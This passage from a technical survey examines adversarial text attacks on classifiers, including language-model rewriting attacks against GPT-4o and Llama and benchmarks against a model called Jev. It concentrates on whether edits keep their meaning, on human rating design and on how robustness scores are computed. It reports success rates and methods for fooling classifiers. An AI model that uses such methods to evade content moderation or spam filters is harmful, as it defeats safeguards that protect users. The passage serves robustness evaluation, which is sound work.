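PromptAttack succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts, while guided rewriting succeeded on 47% to 97% against GPT-4o. Part of the gap comes from better guidance, since PromptAttack makes its edits without analysing the victim's answer. But guided rewriting may also change almost anything that its similarity check allows, and it can try again after a failure. Many attacks succeeded in the first few rounds, which suggests that the freedom to rewrite mattered more than the repetition.

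In those tests, the victim model also wrote the attacks. When GPT-4o wrote them against Llama-3-70B, the success rates were between 48% and 93%, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model the target uses. Both models are old as of late 2026. Newer classifiers may be harder to fool, but newer language models can also write better attacks, so these figures don't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

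### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

The success rates depend on similarity scores from a language model, and Sultana and colleagues found serious errors when they inspected the texts by hand. Many of the spam messages from the lower-compute attack on Llama-3-70B were short fragments of the originals, yet Llama still gave them high similarity scores. This may explain why that attack seemed to beat the guided one on spam. Sultana and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o to score similarity instead.

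They report that rewrites of hateful and toxic texts were often less aggressive than the originals. One toxic comment complained about damage to Wikipedia's credibility, with a lot of swearing and insults. The rewrite kept the complaint and removed the abuse. If a moderator would allow the new comment, the classifier is right to change its answer, and the attack hasn't exposed an error.

All the successful rewrites of hateful and offensive tweets also fooled a classifier not used in the attack. Sultana and colleagues take this as evidence of strong transfer, but the same result would occur if the rewritten tweets were no longer hateful or offensive.

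Other rewrites changed the facts. For example, a false statement that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became a statement that he had supported it, which is a different claim and needs its own fact-check. Some rewritten spam left out the links and phone numbers it needed to serve the spammer's purpose.

Automatic similarity measures can give conflicting results about how much meaning survived. For the tweets rewritten by Llama, the model's own average score was 7.7 out of 10, while the Universal Sentence Encoder gave an average cosine of 0.10. Sultana and colleagues reject the encoder as a measure of meaning, citing two sentences that called the same project a complete success and a complete failure. The encoder gave the pair a cosine of 0.82, while GPT-4o scored it 1 out of 10. But a language model's scores can be unreliable too, since Llama rated the fragments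 as acceptable.

A rewriting attack can produce better paraphrases if it controls meaning more tightly. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests attacks on language models that score academic papers. Human raters scored its paraphrases about as well as ordinary ones for meaning and naturalness. A rewriting loop with no explicit constraint on meaning produced moderately natural text but failed to preserve the content.

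### JevAdvBench and other tests from 2026

Hu and colleagues' benchmark has 862 questions on matters such as customer support and content moderation. A language model proposed most of the edits, and the search used Jev's probabilities to choose among them. Afterwards, language models reviewed the edited texts and removed those whose correct answer might have changed. These are the success rates for edits that reword the text:

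| Edit | Query limit | Success before the review | Success after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,024 | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 256 | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase of one passage | 64 | 10.4% | 8.0% |

Synonyms and paraphrases therefore had little effect on Jev, though the effect was well above the 0.17% noise rate. The review removed most of the apparent vulnerability to synonyms but changed the paraphrase figure much less. Hu and colleagues also tested the same edited texts on eight open models, where synonyms changed 3% to 10% of the correct answers and paraphrases changed 5% to 14%.

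Jev was much weaker against added content. Inserting a flawed argument for a wrong answer changed 77.2% of its correct decisions. This attack adds claims that the original writer never made, so it isn't a rewording, but the result shows that resistance to synonyms is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

The low success rates for rewording are open to doubt too. Every edit got a lenient review, but only edits that had fooled a model got a strict one. Invalid edits that fooled no model could therefore stay in the total and lower the success rate. The reviewers were also imperfect. GPT-6.1 agreed with labels from another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, on only 69% of 52 test cases.

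Lan and colleagues attacked the same version of Jev with older methods. They counted an edited text as valid only if two other language models, working without the answer, both gave it the original label. Charmer changes characters, while SememePSO is the particle-swarm attack on words by Zang and colleagues. The query counts are averages over four test sets:

| Attack | SST-2, all successes | SST-2, label kept | Spam messages, all successes | Spam messages, label kept | Queries |
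|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 94.9% | 59.2% | 83.5% | 50.5% | 5,756 |
| SememePSO | 64.3% | 13.3% | 23.7% | 8.2% | 2,027 |
| TextFooler | 30.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 2.1% | 329 |
| SCPN | 12.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 11 |

TextFooler fooled BERT on about 87% of the MR sentences it classified correctly, so Jev seems much harder to fool with synonyms, although the test sets differ. Charmer shows that Jev still has many weaknesses that an attacker can exploit by making thousands of queries.

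SCPN's successes on SST-2 almost disappeared after the label check, even though people had accepted 77% of its adversarial examples in 2018. The older and newer checks differ, but a stronger victim would also produce this pattern. Suppose a share $q$ of all paraphrases really change the correct label. Let $r$ be the classifier's error rate on the valid ones and $s$ the share of the invalid ones on which it changes its answer. The share of successes that are valid is then

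$$\frac{(1-q)\,r}{(1-q)\,r + q\,s}.$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $s = 0.9$, 86% of successful attacks are valid against a weak classifier with $r = 0.30$, but only 17% are valid against a strong one with $r = 0.01$, using the same paraphrases. As classifiers improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be correct responses to a changed text, so checking validity matters more.

Because language models do that check, an edit that fools both Jev and one of the checkers counts as invalid even when a person would give it the original label. The rates after checking may therefore be too low. They also don't measure whether the edits are grammatical.

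Lan and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a smaller set of 141 edits, for which people made the final decision on every edit that reworded its source. They tested the set on 30 models. Jev's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 27.0%, and that of OpenAI's Decisions service fell from 91.4% to 77.9%. A typical edit would succeed less often than these figures suggest, because Lan and colleagues had developed all the edits against Jev and favoured those that fooled several models. But they did not use OpenAI's service in that selection, so its 13.5-point loss shows that some of the edits also fool a current model the attackers never queried.

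## Checking with human readers that meaning and grammar are kept

Similarity scores and grammar checkers let many bad edits through, so a tester has to show people a sample of the texts that fooled the classifier. Researchers have done this several times for TextFooler. Jin and colleagues, who built the attack, reported that people rated its texts on MR 0.91 out of 1 on average for similarity to the originals. Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts preserve the meaning. The two studies rated different texts, but much of the gap probably comes from what they showed people and asked them.

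### How to run the check

An edit can preserve one of these properties and spoil another, so each needs its own question:

| Property | What the rater sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | One text, edited or original | Is this review positive or negative? |
| Suspicion | One text, edited or original | Did a person write this, or did a computer alter it? |
| Meaning | Both versions, with the changed words highlighted | Do the changes preserve the meaning? |
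| Grammar | Both versions | Do the changes introduce grammatical errors? |

Raters should answer questions about an edited text on its own before comparing it with the original, because a rater who has seen the original already knows its label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy gave each participant five edited texts mixed with five unrelated originals. Participants' labels matched the dataset's for only 88.8% of the originals, so the fair benchmark for edited texts is 88.8% rather than 100%.

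Highlighting matters when raters compare pairs of texts because, as Hauser and colleagues argue, people who see two long documents that differ in only a few words tend to call them similar without checking the details. To compare two attacks, raters can also see the original with one edited version from each attack and choose the better one, as in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024). This ranks the attacks, but the better version may still be unacceptable.

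Raters need clear instructions and a few control questions. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many people agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers added a warning about this and mixed in word pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance". They rejected work from people who got these wrong.

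With several raters per text, one careless answer matters less. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Jin and colleagues used two judges, which leaves no majority when they disagree. Hauser and colleagues used five raters for each swap in context, and Morris and colleagues used ten for each text.

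Extra raters can't make up for a small sample of texts. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen texts passes, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When half the texts pass, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 texts and 5 points for 400. All three studies used about 100 texts per condition.

The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a pass. Morris and colleagues propose an average rating of at least 4 ("agree") on their five-point scale. On Hauser and colleagues' seven-point scale, raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 reduces the share of TextFooler's swaps that pass from 24% to 12%. Anyone who picks the cut-off after seeing the ratings can therefore greatly change the result. The rule should apply to each text separately. If half the texts average 5 and the other half 3, the attack averages 4 overall even though half of its texts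 fail.

### Similar wording or the same meaning

Jin and colleagues asked their two judges, both native English speakers, whether each edited text was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. They scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average on MR was 0.91. The judges also labelled a shuffled mix of originals and edited texts, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. On a five-point scale for grammar, the originals averaged 4.22 and the edited texts 4.01.

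Morris and colleagues object to asking people whether two sentences are "similar", because people may say yes when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. The researchers instead asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, whether the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 out of 5, between "not sure" and "agree". On the movie-review dataset MR, the average was 3.37, or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

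The wording of the question can't explain the whole difference between 0.91 and 0.59. The MR texts that Jin and colleagues used came from an attack on WordLSTM, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, which takes more edits to fool. On average, only about five of the ten paid workers chose the most common answer for a text, so a rating from one or two people would be unreliable.

Morris and colleagues used the grammar checker LanguageTool, which found more errors in the edited version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts. The share was 28.3% on MR and 61.2% on Yelp, whose longer reviews offer more chances for an error. Many were mistakes people seldom make, such as "they don't really want to knew". Across 3,115 texts from TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural rose from 20 to 294.

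These results are compatible with the high grammar scores that Jin and colleagues' judges gave. A text can gain an error and still be mostly grammatical, and the judges scored each text by itself without looking for new errors.

### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues narrowed the question further. They showed people an 11-word fragment before and after a single swap, with the changed word highlighted, and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. They did this for 100 swaps from each of four attacks, then estimated what share of each attack's successful texts was valid:

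| Attack | Average rating, 1 to 7 | Swaps rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Below 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

The last column is the source of their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. Nobody rated whole texts for it. Hauser and colleagues calculated it by assuming that a text is valid only if every swap in it is acceptable. Let $q$ be the share of acceptable swaps and $p(i)$ the share of successful texts with $i$ swaps. Then

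$$P(\text{valid}) = \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so a text passes 24% of the time with one swap, 5.8% ($0.24^2$) with two, and 1.4% with three. Nearly all the valid texts must therefore have only one or two swaps. Texts with so few swaps made up only 11% of the adversarial examples TextFooler generated from the AG News training set and 26% of those from Yelp.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the quality of one swap is independent of the next. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but argue that it makes their estimate too high. One of their reasons is that the last swap tends to be the mildest, because most of the attacks choose it for its similarity to the original. Suppose that last swaps pass 36% of the time and earlier ones 12%. The average for a two-swap text is 24%, which would give a 5.8% chance that both pass, but the actual chance is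 4.3%. However, a text with one swap has only a last swap, so it would pass 36% of the time. Single-swap texts contribute so much to the total that the estimate could be too low or too high.

Good swaps may also be concentrated in certain texts, since some sentences contain more words with close synonyms. If 40% of swaps passed in half the texts and 8% in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 8.3% of two-swap texts and 3.2% of three-swap texts would pass. The sample is also small. With 24 passes out of 100, the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 33%, which would mean that between 3% and 11% of two-swap texts pass. Under any of these corrections, far fewer than half of TextFooler's heavily edited texts would be valid.

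Requiring every swap to pass makes a bigger difference. If a three-swap text were allowed one bad swap, 14.5% of such texts would pass instead of 1.4%. One odd word may not change what a reader takes from a long review, but it can reverse the meaning of a short text. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a description of a film. The 96% is therefore best understood as an estimate of how many texts contain at least one swap that readers would reject, not of how many have lost their overall message.

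### Whether readers notice the edits

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, surveying 378 people about texts from nine attacks on movie and business reviews. Participants judged 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right 69.5% of the time. Morris and colleagues' raters scored almost the same, 69.2%, on TextFooler's edits to MR, where guessing would give 50%.

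These are the results for seven of the nine attacks. The meaning question had a scale from 1 to 4:

| Texts | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 | Judged to have new grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 | 48.0% |
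| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 | 16.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 | 40.6% |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

CLARE and BAE introduced the fewest grammatical errors but did worst on meaning and labels, probably because the words they take from a masked language model are fluent but often change the meaning. TextFooler's texts usually keep their label, but half of them gain a grammatical error. The ranking depends on which property is checked, since CLARE came first on grammar but joint last on labels.

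The 60.3% figure is probably higher than it would be for typical attack outputs. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed, and suspicion rose with the number of changes. They also told participants about computer-altered text at the start, which most people reading a review would not have in mind. Results may also differ for other kinds of text. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators with academic writing experience had difficulty detecting synonym swaps in papers, even when they knew an attack had taken place.

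The study also reports three odd results about grammar, which may come from a mix-up in the analysis. Participants reportedly suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. They also reportedly saw fewer errors in more heavily edited texts, and more in CLARE's texts than in any others. But participants were answering whether the text respected grammar rules, so if "yes" answers were counted as errors, reversing the answers would remove all three oddities. The last column of the table comes from a separate question, so this problem would not affect it.

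### When one word changes the facts

Attacks on misinformation classifiers have done especially badly in human checks. In the 2024 InCrediblAE competition, teams tried to fool classifiers for tasks such as fact-checking and propaganda detection. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that used CLARE on some tasks and combined word-embedding swaps with TextFooler on others. The entry's texts scored between 0.68 and 0.86 on an automatic measure of meaning preservation, but human annotators found that only 11% preserved the meaning.

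Lewoniewski and colleagues inspected some of the edits themselves and found that about half added false information, such as changing "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, as when *Grease* went from not having a soundtrack to including one. They point out that their texts averaged six sentences, so most of the content survived. This would be a reasonable defence for a film review, but in fact-checking the altered sentence may be the claim itself, and changing it can change the correct label.

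*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports even worse results. Annotators found that 7% of the team's adversarial texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. All of these texts came from the fact-checking task, and nearly all were made to fool a model trained to resist attacks, so they may be worse than the team's usual output.

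One remedy is to discard the texts that fail the human check and publish the rest as a fixed test. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark this way, after running 14 attack methods on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. About 90% of the attacks' outputs either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators too. Later users of the benchmark don't need to repeat the human check, but its texts were designed to fool older models, so a newer model may pass and still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

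### TFAdjusted: setting the filters by human judgement

Morris and colleagues used their ratings to build a stricter attack. They first asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between word vectors at 0.9. They then generated texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity and had people rate 100 texts at each. They chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the edits preserved the meaning. This threshold applies to scores from a BERT-based encoder, so it isn't comparable with TextFooler's 0.878. They also used LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to reject any edit that added an error.

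The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches in the same way as TextFooler. These are the results against BERT:

| Test set | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

The edits also became harder to spot. Raters' accuracy at telling real from altered MR sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. In one of the convincing examples that remained, BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive when "films" replaced "film".

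Morris and colleagues conclude that language classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the low success rates probably understate how many valid examples exist. Hauser and colleagues argue that the strict thresholds also exclude swaps that human raters accepted. The thresholds may have excluded TextFooler's change of "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which fooled BERT. TFAdjusted, which applies them, found no adversarial example for that sentence.

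The quality of TFAdjusted's texts is also less certain than the averages suggest. The average for Yelp is just below the researchers' threshold of 4, and even where the average is slightly above 4, many individual texts may score lower. The paper reports no new grammatical errors, but the researchers used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to measure the errors, and it often misses wrong verb forms.

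To find out which filter held the attack back, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table shows the attack's success rate:

| Filters in use | MR | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence filter | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word filter | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

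The word filter blocked by far the most attacks. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even though the strict sentence filter was still on. This fits the earlier finding that changing one word barely changes the vector of a long text. The grammar check made little difference, perhaps because the other two filters had already removed most of the edits it would have caught. Nobody rated the texts produced with a filter removed, so the experiment shows how much each filter lowers the attack's success rate but not how much it improves the edits.

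### When an unchanged label is enough

An edit that changes a text's meaning but not its correct label can still show that a classifier made an error, though all these criticisms assume that meaning must be preserved. Dyrmishi and colleagues judge attacks by whether the label is unchanged, and TextFooler does well by this standard. People gave its texts the original label 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from 88.8% for real reviews. Three of the other eight attacks also did not differ significantly from real reviews.

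TextFooler has an estimated validity of 4% in one study and 86% in another because the studies apply different standards. The first requires every swap to preserve its fragment's meaning, while the second requires only that a reader can tell whether the text is praise or criticism. The two standards are easy to confuse. For example, *Robustness in Both Domains* reports that 56.5% of the edits by Hou and colleagues' attack TextGrad changed the meaning, although their annotators had only labelled the texts as positive or negative.

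The label standard is reasonable for sentiment, but agreement rates need some care when there are only two labels, because guessing gives 50%. Suppose that raters recognise the original sentiment in a share $v$ of texts and guess on the rest. They will then give the original label with probability

$$a = v + \frac{1-v}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 2a - 1.$$

Agreement averaged 71.9% over all nine attacks. This would mean that people recognised the sentiment in only 44% of the edited texts, compared with 78% of the originals. For BAE and CLARE, they would have recognised it in 11% of the edited texts.

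A text can also keep its label and still be unrealistic. In a film review, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" without changing the overall verdict. A classifier's error on this sentence is real, but it may reflect how the model handles rare words more than how it handles reviews. The error matters more if an attacker would be willing to send such a text, as a spammer might.

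### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so recent studies often use a language model to rate all the texts and people to rate a sample. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label texts from five label-only attacks on BERT, and asked ten volunteers to label 50 texts from each attack on each of two test sets. The table shows how often each gave the original label:

| Attack | MR, GPT-4o | MR, people | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, people |
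|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o's average ratings are within about four points of the human averages. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two groups of texts came from attacks with different query limits, and similar averages can hide disagreement about individual texts. Human raters and GPT-4o both judged that about a third of the MR texts no longer had their original label. GPT-4o also rated only 38% of the MR texts and 16% of the AG News texts from LBA, the best of the five attacks, as fully understandable.

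Judging whether two texts mean the same is harder to validate than assigning a label. For *perturber*, the library of text edits, the developers had Llama 3.3 judge whether the texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same. They also measured how many characters had changed, because a high rate of "same meaning" verdicts would prove little if the texts were nearly identical. They took three answers for each pair at temperature zero, which removes most of a model's random variation, so the answers are closer to one opinion repeated than to three independent ratings.

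*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings of rewrites meant to fool detectors of AI-written text. GPT-4o's average scores for meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5, depending on the type of edit. Three people rated 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But staying on topic is a much weaker condition than preserving meaning, and the rewrite that turned an athlete into a maid would arguably meet it.

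*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the rest. Results depended on the property being judged. On a set of text summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for the other two qualities. A model that labels sentiment as reliably as people do may therefore still judge poorly whether an edit preserves meaning, so a tester needs a separate sample of human ratings for each question.

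## Computing and reporting a robustness score

A robustness score starts from three counts. Let $N$ be the number of test texts, $C$ the number that the victim model classifies correctly before the attack, and $S$ the number of those for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{after-attack accuracy} = \frac{C-S}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{S}{C}.$$

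When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, clean accuracy was 86.0% and after-attack accuracy was 11.5%. BERT classified 860 sentences correctly before the attack and 115 after it, so TextFooler succeeded on 745 of the 860, a success rate of 86.6%. The two accuracies are enough to calculate this rate, as $1 - 11.5/86.0$.

TFAdjusted, the version of TextFooler whose filters Morris and colleagues set using human ratings, succeeded on only 10.6% of the MR sentences it attacked. With the same clean accuracy of 86.0%, accuracy after the attack would be $86.0\% \times (1 - 0.106)$, or about 76.9%.

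A BERT model fine-tuned on MR stays right 11.5% of the time when an attacker may use any edit that passes TextFooler's loose filters, and 76.9% of the time when the edits must also pass strict filters on meaning and grammar. A spam filter's owner may care more about the lower figure, since spammers can tolerate odd wording.

### Denominators and averages

The same run can produce other "success rates" if the denominator changes:

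| Calculation | TextFooler against BERT on MR |
|---|---|
| Successes out of correctly classified texts | 745/860 = 86.6% |
| Successes out of all test texts | 745/1,000 = 74.5% |
| All wrong answers after the attack, including the original errors | 885/1,000 = 88.5% |

Papers don't always make clear which formula they use. *GenFighter* (2024), a paper on defending classifiers, divides successes by "total attempted texts", which gives 86.6% here if the attack skips texts the model already gets wrong and 74.5% if it doesn't. Jin and colleagues describe their rate as wrong predictions divided by adversarial examples, but their numbers match the first formula in the table. On the entailment dataset SNLI, they cut one model's accuracy from 84.3% to 3.5%, a drop of 80.8 points, and report a success rate of 95.8%, which is 80.8/84.3.

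Even when computed only over the texts a model classified correctly before the attack, a success rate can rank two models misleadingly. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 45% and another's from 60% to 40%. The success rates are 50% and 33%, so the second model seems more robust, although the first still classifies more texts correctly under attack.

Clean and after-attack accuracy should also be measured on the same texts. *GenFighter* measures clean accuracy on the full test set but attacks a random 1,000 texts. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, BERT scored 92.2% on all of IMDB and 90.9% on the sample they attacked. If a weak attack lowered accuracy on that sample to 88%, its success rate would be 3.2%, but using the full-set accuracy as the baseline would give 4.6%.

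Three averages describe what the attack did to the texts and how much it cost:

$$\text{share of words changed} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{d_i}{n_i}, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\cos\big(E(x_i), E(x'_i)\big), \qquad \text{mean queries} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} q_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of changed words in text $i$, $n_i$ is its length, $E$ is the sentence encoder and $q_i$ is the number of queries. The first two averages cover only successful attacks, so they can make an attack that rarely succeeds look better than it is. For example, an attack that fools the model only on sentences where one swap is enough will have a low share of changed words.

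Papers compute the third average, the number of queries, in different ways. Belde and colleagues count queries for successful attacks only. Suppose a successful attack takes 100 queries and a failed one takes 400. The average over successes is 100 whatever the success rate, but the average over all attacked texts is 130 when the attack succeeds 90% of the time and 370 when it succeeds 10% of the time. A low average can also mean that the filters left the attack few candidates to try, which is why TextFooler's search used fewer queries under TFAdjusted's constraints than under its own.

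### Sampling error and retraining

The margin-of-error formula for human ratings also applies to test texts. For an after-attack accuracy of 11.5% on 1,000 texts, it gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.115 \times 0.885}{1000}} \approx 0.020,$$

or about 2 percentage points either way. On 100 texts the margin would be 6.3 points. Small samples are common with slow attacks. In tests of their software library TextAttack, Morris and colleagues used only 100 IMDB reviews because some attacks took more than four days to get through 1,000.

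The formula is unreliable when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. TextFooler succeeded on 100.0% of the IMDB reviews in that test, so the formula gives a margin of zero. A better rule is that if an event never happens in $n$ trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. With roughly 100 attacked reviews and no failures, the true success rate could be as low as 97%.

To compare two attacks run on the same texts, what matters is how often they disagree. If attack A alone fools the model on $b$ texts and attack B alone on $c$ texts, the after-attack accuracies differ by $(b-c)/n$, with a margin of about

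$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose attack A reduces a model's accuracy on 1,000 texts to 10.0% and attack B reduces it to 11.5%. If A succeeds on every text that B does and on 15 more, the difference is $1.5 \pm 0.8$ points, which is convincing evidence that A is better. If A alone succeeds on 55 texts and B alone on 40, the difference is $1.5 \pm 1.9$ points, and A may not be better.

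These margins don't cover variation between training runs. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa three times on the same movie-review sentences, changing only the random seed. TextFooler's attacks reduced the three models' accuracies to 3.3%, 5.8% and 9.3% on 1,821 test sentences. The sampling margin is at most 1.4 points for each, so much of the spread comes from training. Supporting a claim about a kind of model, rather than one trained copy, therefore requires testing several copies.

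### Discounting for invalid examples

Suppose human readers accept a share $v$ of a random sample of the successful texts. If the attack's success rate is $s$ and the clean accuracy is $A_0$, then

$$\text{valid success rate} = s\,v, \qquad \text{accuracy after valid attacks} = A_0(1 - s\,v).$$

The acceptance shares below come from the human studies by Dyrmishi and colleagues and by Hauser and colleagues. Those studies used other runs of TextFooler, so the results only illustrate the calculation:

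| What readers must accept | Share accepted | Valid success rate | Accuracy left on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | – | 86.6% | 11.5% |
| The text keeps its original label | 85.9% | 74.4% | 22.0% |
| Every swap preserves the meaning | 4% | 3.5% | 83.0% |

The sample of rated texts often contributes most of the error in the valid success rate. If the 85.9% came from 100 texts, its margin of error would be 6.8 points, which would add 5.9 points of uncertainty to the valid success rate. The sample of 860 attacked sentences adds only about 2 points.

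Discounting also treats a text as safe whenever readers reject its adversarial example. But TextFooler stops once an edit changes the prediction. If it had continued, it might have found an edit to the same text that readers would accept. The discounted accuracy is therefore probably too high.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Let $B(x)$ be the set of all permitted versions of a text $x$, including $x$ itself. The accuracy that a tester would like to know is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly in every permitted version:

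$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x') = y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An attack tries only some of the versions in $B(x)$. A model that is right on all of them is right on the ones the attack tried, but it can be right on those and wrong on another. The measured accuracy can therefore equal $A_{\text{worst}}$ or exceed it, but never fall below it. A lower limit requires a proof, which is the purpose of certified accuracy.

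BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% under the version of TextFooler that picks words at random, so a tester who ran only that version would have overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by more than 56 points.

The argument holds only if the attack stays inside $B(x)$. TextFooler's 11.5% is not an upper limit for edits that preserve meaning, because many of its edits don't. A weak search overstates a model's robustness and weak filters understate it, so the two errors can partly cancel and produce a plausible number even though both the search and the filters are weak.

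### Query limits, text length and the choice of attack

A query limit weakens the search and so raises the measured accuracy. Against BERT on IMDB, TextFooler had a success rate of 85.0% without a limit but 7.1% in the SEP-Attack tests, which allowed 100 queries. The two BERT models came from different training runs, but the limit could explain most of the drop.

Instead of choosing a single query limit, a tester can record how many queries the attack needed to first fool the model on each text. If the attack succeeded on $S(q)$ texts within $q$ queries, the accuracy at that limit is $(C - S(q))/N$, where $C$ is the number of texts the model classified correctly before the attack and $N$ is the total number of texts. One run then gives the whole curve of accuracy against query limit. This works for attacks such as TextFooler, which would take the same steps under any limit. An attack that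 adjusts its steps to the limit needs a new run for each one.

The same limit on queries or word changes affects short and long texts differently. A hundred queries is five per word for an MR sentence but less than one for every two words of an IMDB review. An attack that can change 10% of the words can swap two in the sentence and 21 in the review. Longer texts also contain more evidence for the correct label, so they aren't always easier to attack.

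The choice of test set can even reverse which of two models appears more robust. Belde and colleagues attacked the language models DeBERTa and T5 with the same greedy method on two sets of long reviews. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 70% of texts against DeBERTa and 99% against T5, but on Yelp it succeeded on 95% against DeBERTa and 74% against T5.

The choice of attack matters even more. Morris and colleagues trained one small recurrent network on 3,000 movie-review sentences and attacked it in five ways:

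| Attack | Edits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.3% |
| HotFlip | At most two word swaps, chosen by gradient | 64.6% |
| Pruthi | Common typing errors in a limited number of words | 59.0% |
| BAE | Words predicted by BERT | 25.5% |
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 23.5% |
| TextFooler | Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | 2.2% |

A tester could report anything from 2% to 65% for this model, depending on the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports attacks on twenty widely used public models across four datasets. Success rates ranged from 30% to 78% and again varied significantly with the attack method.

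### Combining attacks

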